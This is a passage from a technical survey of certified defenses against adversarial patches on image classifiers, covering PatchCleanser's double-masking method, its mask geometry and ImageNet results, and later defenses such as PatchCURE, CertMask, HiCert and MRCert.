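The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to any network. To certify an image, the defender only has to run the classifier on the clean image under every pair of masks and check each prediction against the correct label. The defender can do this for a test set but not for new photographs, whose correct labels are unknown. The certified share of the test set estimates how often the guarantee will hold in use, but the defender can't tell which new images it covers.

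Many of the images that fail the check are probably vulnerable. The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group outlines an attack on them that it doesn't expect to be very hard. The attacker finds two masks that together produce a wrong label, puts the patch under one of them, and trains the patch to make the majority label wrong. The correct label then fails the second round.

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 1,000 ImageNet images with patches trained against the undefended classifier, but they have not released code for this attack. Accuracy was 77.2% when the attacker tried one location and 69.9% with ten locations and twice as many training steps. Certified accuracy was 63.6%. An attack designed for PatchCleanser would probably bring accuracy closer to that figure.

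### Building the mask set

Trying a mask at every pixel would take far too long on a large image. Xiang and colleagues instead move the mask in larger steps and enlarge it so that no patch can fit between two positions. Along one axis of an image n pixels wide, with a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions, the step s and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

For a 224×224 image, a 32×32 patch and six positions per axis, the step is 193/6 rounded up, or 33 pixels, and the mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to end at the edge of the image. A patch starting at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, the last pixel of the first mask, and a patch starting one pixel later lies under the second mask.

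Six positions on each axis give 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image. Certifying one image requires classifying 36 copies with one mask and 36 × 35/2 = 630 copies with two different masks, or 666 in total. The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a vision transformer takes 38 to 40 hours on one graphics card.

Using fewer masks makes the defense faster, but each mask has to be larger. With two positions per axis, the step is 97 pixels and the mask is 128 pixels wide, so each of the four masks hides about a third of the image. The classifier then makes more mistakes, and fewer images pass the check.

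### Accuracy and time on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with earlier defenses on ImageNet, using a square patch that covers 2% of the image. They measured running times on one graphics card, processing one image at a time.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
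| PatchCleanser, vision transformer, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 14 ms |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |

The same vision transformer without a defense has a clean accuracy of 84.8% and takes 17 ms. PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point, and its certified accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier defense in the table. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, it reached 98.7% clean accuracy and certified 89.1% of images, while BagCert certified 60.0%.

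Part of the improvement comes from a stronger network. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser certified 53.0% of ImageNet images, still twice PatchGuard's figure, although this ResNet was also well trained, with 82.3% accuracy before any defense. The smoothed vision transformer of Salman and colleagues, which appeared two months after PatchCleanser, is a closer comparison and certified 38.3%.

PatchCleanser also benefits from training on partly hidden images. Xiang and colleagues blanked out two 128×128 squares at random places in each training image. This raised the certified share on ImageNet from 41.6% to 53.0% for the ResNet, but only from 59.4% to 62.1% for the vision transformer, which already tolerated missing regions better.

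Recovering the correct label sacrificed little performance compared with only detecting an attack. Xiang and colleagues ran a simplified Minority Reports with the same masks and the same vision transformer, and it certified detection for up to 74.3% of images. At that setting any disagreement raises the alarm, so the defense answers correctly only on clean images it can also certify, which limits its clean accuracy to 74.3% as well. With the alarm threshold set for a clean accuracy of about 84%, Minority Reports certified about 60% of images, much the same as PatchCleanser, which always gives a label.

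PatchCleanser's main drawback is that it is slow. Running the classifier on 36 masked images at 17 ms each takes about 600 ms, which is most of the 672 ms. These times are for clean images, where few first-round predictions disagree with the majority and need a second round. In the worst case the defense needs all 666 masked images, which would take about 11 seconds at the same speed. The PatchGuard paper reported shorter times than the table does (16.6 ms for PatchGuard with BagNet), so the times in the table are best compared only with one another.

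Xiang and colleagues offer a faster second round, called challenger masking. It takes two masks that produced different labels, applies both to the image, and drops the one whose label loses, repeating this until only one label remains. Each mask enters as a challenger at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. The certificates are the same, because under two-mask correctness a mask that covers the patch never loses. Clean accuracy is slightly lower, since a wrong label can win without being stable under every second mask.

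### Limits on size, shape and number

Like PatchGuard, PatchCleanser loses its guarantee if the patch is larger than the defender assumed when building the masks. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues note in their survey that this is a practical problem for a car, because a sticker on a sign fills more of the camera's view as the car approaches.

Building masks for a larger patch than the real one is safe and hardly changes clean accuracy, but PatchCleanser then certifies fewer images. With masks built for a 64×64 patch, it certified 46.1% of ImageNet images. That share stays the same if the real patch is 32×32, a quarter of the area, because the certification check depends only on the masks.

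For a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image, the share of images certified falls to 20.5%, while clean accuracy stays above 80%. At this patch size, the masks are 130 pixels wide, and two of them can hide almost two thirds of the image.

Patches of other shapes need their own masks. Xiang and colleagues showed that every rectangle covering at most 1% of the image, from long strips to squares, fits inside at least one of six larger rectangles, such as 12×83 or 23×38 pixels. They then built masks for those six. For example, a rectangle 10 pixels high can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside the 12×83 one. The certified share was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only a square covering 1% of the image.

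Against two patches, each mask in the set becomes a pair of masks, and a certificate requires the correct label under every combination of two pairs. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of images against two squares each covering 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against a single square covering 2%. The experiments with rectangles and with two patches used only 500 images, which leaves an error of about four points either way, much smaller than the drops of 17 to 18 points. The sample was small because of computing time, as the test with two patches took about 100 hours even with five mask positions per axis.

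Certified accuracy also varies with the image's content. It was generally higher for large objects, which a mask is less likely to hide completely. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of some ImageNet classes, including hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of the images of Appenzeller dogs and of screens.

With ordinary classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs in Saxena and Verma's *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), because a single mask can hide the small central symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Training a ResNet-50 on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised the share of signs certified with that model from 4.8% to 60.0%.

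## Later certified defenses, 2023 to 2026: speed, higher scores and certificates for attacked images

PatchCleanser has to classify dozens of masked copies of every image, and it fails to certify about 38% of ImageNet images against a 32×32 patch. Since 2023, researchers have tried to make the method faster and to certify more images. Some have also tried to certify new images that may already contain a patch, because the existing certificates apply only to clean test images with known labels.

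### Training on the most harmful masks

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks, but its training uses random squares, most of which hide nothing important. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead train on the pair of masks that gives the classifier the highest loss.

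Trying all 666 combinations of one or two masks on every training image would take too long, so Saha and colleagues search greedily. They try each mask alone, keep the worst one, and then try each of the others together with it, which takes 71 classifications. A further shortcut reduces this to 26 by trying nine larger masks first and then only the four smaller ones that cover the worst of the nine.

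For a vision transformer on ImageNet, this training raised the share of images certified against a patch covering 3% of the image from 58.1% to 62.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. For a 1% patch, the certified share rose by only 0.4 points. The gain comes from choosing hard pairs of masks, since the certified share for the 3% patch was 58.3% after training on random pairs from the same mask sets.

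The training also makes it more attractive to save computation by using fewer masks. With nine masks, the new classifier certified 57.7% of images, almost as many as the old one did with 36, although its clean accuracy was two points lower.

### PatchCURE: masking inside the network

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the approaches of PatchGuard, which runs its network only once, and PatchCleanser, which reruns its network for every mask. It splits a network into two parts, the first of which has small receptive fields and runs once. Double masking then hides some of that part's features instead of pixels, so only the second part reruns for each mask.

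PatchCURE's main example is a vision transformer that divides a 224×224 image into 14 columns of 14 tokens, each covering 16×16 pixels. In an ordinary transformer, a patch on a single token can corrupt all the others. In the first part of PatchCURE, tokens exchange information only within small groups, such as one column. A 32-pixel patch can then corrupt at most three columns, because (32 + 16 − 1)/16 rounds up to 3. A mask three columns wide can remove all the corrupted features, so PatchCleanser's proof still works with features in place of pixels.

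The position of the cut determines the balance between speed and robustness. A cut before the first layer gives PatchCleanser itself. With a cut after the last layer, the second part only averages the features and applies one linear layer, so repeating it dozens of times takes very little computation. These versions run about as fast as an undefended transformer. They certify over 18 percentage points more ImageNet images than earlier fast defenses, and more than any earlier slow defense except PatchCleanser.

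*MRCert* reports that a cut halfway through the transformer's 12 layers gave 81.4% clean accuracy and certified 53.4% of images against a 32×32 patch. PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of images.

### CertMask: a higher score without a proof of recovery

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a much larger improvement with *CertMask*, which uses a single round of masks. On ImageNet, they report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy for a patch covering 2% of the image. They describe the guarantee as certified recovery.

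CertMask places its masks so that every possible patch lies entirely under at least k of them, with k = 6 in the main experiments. It applies each mask to a separate copy of the image and classifies each copy. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it outputs that one, on the assumption that those k copies are the ones with the patch hidden. Otherwise it outputs the most common label.

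The paper proves four geometric theorems. They state when a mask covers a patch, the minimum number of masks needed to cover every patch position in one dimension, the minimum needed to cover every position k times in two dimensions, and how close a simple layout comes to that minimum. None of them proves that a label appearing exactly k times is correct.

The rule can fail even in the simplest case, k = 1. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a photograph of a dog. The mask that covers the patch gives "dog", another mask gives "fox", and the rest give "cat". Two labels each appear exactly once, and the rule cannot choose between them. PatchCleanser would add a second mask to each of those two masked copies and find that the label does not stay "fox" for every position of the second mask.

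A less thorough attack can also succeed. If a second mask also gives "dog", then no label appears exactly once, and the defense outputs "cat". This could easily happen by accident, because with 48-pixel masks placed 16 pixels apart, one mask may cover a 32-pixel patch completely while the next leaves only one column of its pixels visible. That strip will often be too small to change the label.

A better rule for choosing among the labels would not fix this. A second photograph, of a fox, could have its patch under the mask that gave "fox" for the first photograph. An attacker might make it produce the same labels as the first: "fox" under that mask, "dog" under the mask that gave "dog" before, and "cat" under all the others. Any rule that uses only these labels must give the same answer for both photographs, so it will be wrong about at least one. This can happen even if the classifier labels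 both clean photographs correctly under each mask applied alone, so that condition cannot guarantee recovery for an arbitrary classifier.

They can guarantee detection, as in Minority Reports, and the reported scores look like detection results. CertMask's 75.5% is close to the simplified Minority Reports' 74.3% for detection at the same patch size.

The paper's tests of k support this. With a 3% patch and k = 1, CertMask certified 78.6% of images. Using six copies of each mask in the same position also gave 78.6%, as expected, because identical masks produce identical labels. Shifting the masks to give six-fold coverage lowered the figure to 74.0%, which is consistent with a check that fails if any mask gives a wrong label.

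PatchCleanser uses random masks only in training, and its defense places masks at fixed positions, although Lyu and colleagues attribute part of their advantage to avoiding its random masks. The 75.5% comes without a proof of recovery, so it is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

The claim about speed also needs qualification. CertMask's cost grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with its square. But CertMask uses far more masks. For an image L pixels wide, masks M pixels wide and a patch p pixels wide, its formula gives

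⌈aL/(M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL/(M − p)⌉

masks, where a and b are the numbers of overlapping masks along each axis and a × b = k. In the main ImageNet experiment, L is 224, M is 48, p is about 32, a is 3 and b is 2. This comes to 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser classifies 36 copies of most clean images and 666 at worst.

Larger masks would reduce CertMask's computation. With 64-pixel masks, the size PatchCleanser uses for this patch, CertMask would need to classify 294 masked images. That is fewer than PatchCleanser classifies in its worst case, but eight times as many as in its usual first round.

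### HiCert: using low confidence to detect attacks

Defenses that explicitly aim at detection have also improved. Their usual check, which can be called one-mask agreement, is Minority Reports at its strictest setting, where any disagreement between predictions raises an alarm. An image loses its certificate if its label is wrong under even one mask.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues noticed in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) that classifiers usually have low confidence in these wrong labels. Their defense, HiCert, tolerates a wrong label on a masked copy if the classifier's confidence in that label is below a threshold. To compensate, it raises an alarm whenever a masked copy's label differs from the full image's label or has a confidence below the threshold.

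The proof again depends on the mask that covers the patch, since the attacker cannot change the label or the confidence under that mask. If the label there is correct, it differs from the wrong label of the full attacked image, and HiCert raises an alarm. If the label is wrong, its confidence must be below the threshold, since HiCert has certified the clean image. The low confidence also triggers an alarm, even if the label matches the one the attacker wanted.

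On ImageNet with a 32×32 patch, one-mask agreement certified 69.3% of images and raised false alarms on 16.0% of correctly labeled clean images. With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified 82.0%, almost every image that its classifier labels correctly, but its false alarm rate was 48.6%. With a threshold of 0.5, it certified 77.9% with a false alarm rate of 25.6%.

The higher certified share is therefore misleading if an alarm makes the answer unusable. HiCert gave a correct label, a certificate and no alarm for only 42.4% of clean images at the higher threshold, compared with 69.3% for one-mask agreement. With a threshold of 1, it would certify every image by raising an alarm on all of them. HiCert makes more sense for a checkpoint where staff can inspect doubtful cases. When it raised no alarm on a clean image, the label was correct 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one-mask agreement.

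Zhou and colleagues also attacked the certified detectors, which they believe nobody had done before. They took 500 images from each of three datasets and optimized patches against the classifier from 80 random starting points, with 150 steps each. After every step, they checked whether the defense raised an alarm. They counted a defense as beaten on an image if any patched version got a wrong label without an alarm.

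On ImageNet, the attack beat one-mask agreement on more than a quarter of the images at every patch size tested, and HiCert on fewer than a fifth. With 32×32 patches, it succeeded on almost all the images that one-mask agreement had failed to certify. The attacks did not violate any certificate, but they show that an ImageNet image without one is usually vulnerable in practice, even to patches that were not optimized to avoid an alarm. The count includes some images that the classifier had mislabeled before the attack.

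### MRCert: certificates for images that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's check needs the correct label, so a user can't use it to tell whether the predicted label for a new image can be trusted. The natural substitute for the correct label is the one the classifier gives to the full image.

This works for clean images but never for an image whose label an attack has changed. Suppose the classifier labels a patched photograph of a dog "cat". When a mask covers the patch, the classifier receives only clean pixels and outputs "dog". The two labels differ, so the check fails. *MRCert* proves that the check always fails when an attack has changed the classifier's label for a certified image. PatchCleanser still returns "dog", but it cannot certify that answer.

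A useful certificate for an attacked image would guarantee that the defense gives the same answer for every image that differs from it by one patch, including the clean original. But the defender does not know which of these images is the original, and some contain two patches, the one already present and another elsewhere. A defense that can recover from only one patch may fail on these.

MRCert therefore adapts the number of masks to the image. It returns a label in one of these ways, trying them in order:

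- If the full image keeps its label under every pair of masks, MRCert returns that label.
- Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added, and returns that label.
- Otherwise, it looks for two masks whose label stays the same when any two more are added.
- If all of this fails, it returns the label of the full image.

The certificate requires a stricter test. An image that keeps its label under every pair of masks gets a certificate if it also keeps that label under every set of three. Any other image needs at least one mask for which the predicted label stays the same when any three more are added. One of the three extra masks can cover a possible second patch, and the other two are used to repeat the usual test.

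In the dog example, the first mask covers the patch, leaving only the clean photograph with one part hidden. If the classifier labels the clean photograph "dog" under every combination of four masks, adding three more masks cannot change the label. MRCert then returns "dog" with a certificate. A clean image that passes this four-mask test keeps its certificate under any allowed attack.

The certificate assumes that the image contains at most one patch of the stated size. It guarantees only that the defense's label for the image matches its label for the clean version, so it can certify a wrong label if the defense would mislabel the clean version.

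The table compares MRCert's ImageNet results with those of PatchCURE and VOT, a later relative of the smoothed vision transformers. VOT can also certify attacked images, because it checks the lead in its vote, which it can do on any image. The last column gives the share of clean images that are guaranteed to keep a certificate after an attack.

| Defense | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified in the usual sense | Certificate survives an attack |
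|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16×16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| VOT | 16×16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| MRCert | 16×16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32×32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| VOT | 32×32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 32×32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert keeps PatchCURE's clean accuracy but certifies fewer images even in the usual sense, because a clean image has to pass a test with three masks instead of two. The drop to 15.6% occurs because larger patches need wider masks. MRCert uses the version of PatchCURE whose tokens exchange information within columns, so a mask for a 32-pixel patch hides at least three of the 14 columns, and four masks can hide 12. For a 48-pixel patch, each mask has to hide four columns, so four masks can cover the whole image.

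Smaller masks on the image itself might do better. PatchCleanser uses the same four-mask test to certify an image against two patches, and 45.8% of images passed it when each patch covered 1% of the image. With MRCert, 38.7% passed, even though a 16×16 patch covers only half as much.

The difficulty is the computing time needed to run the network on every combination of masks. PatchCleanser's 36 masks form 66,711 combinations of one to four masks. MRCert's masks are three columns wide and have only 12 possible positions, so they form 793. It also reruns only the second half of the network for each combination. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to run certification on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, about as long as PatchCleanser takes with two masks.

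The MRCert paper also tested both defenses on 500 attacked ImageNet images, using patches optimized against the shared classifier but not against the recovery procedure. With 32×32 patches, the undefended classifier got every image wrong. PatchCURE returned the correct label for 62.2% of the images but could not certify any. MRCert returned the correct label for 49.0%, and issued a certificate with the correct label for 24.8%.
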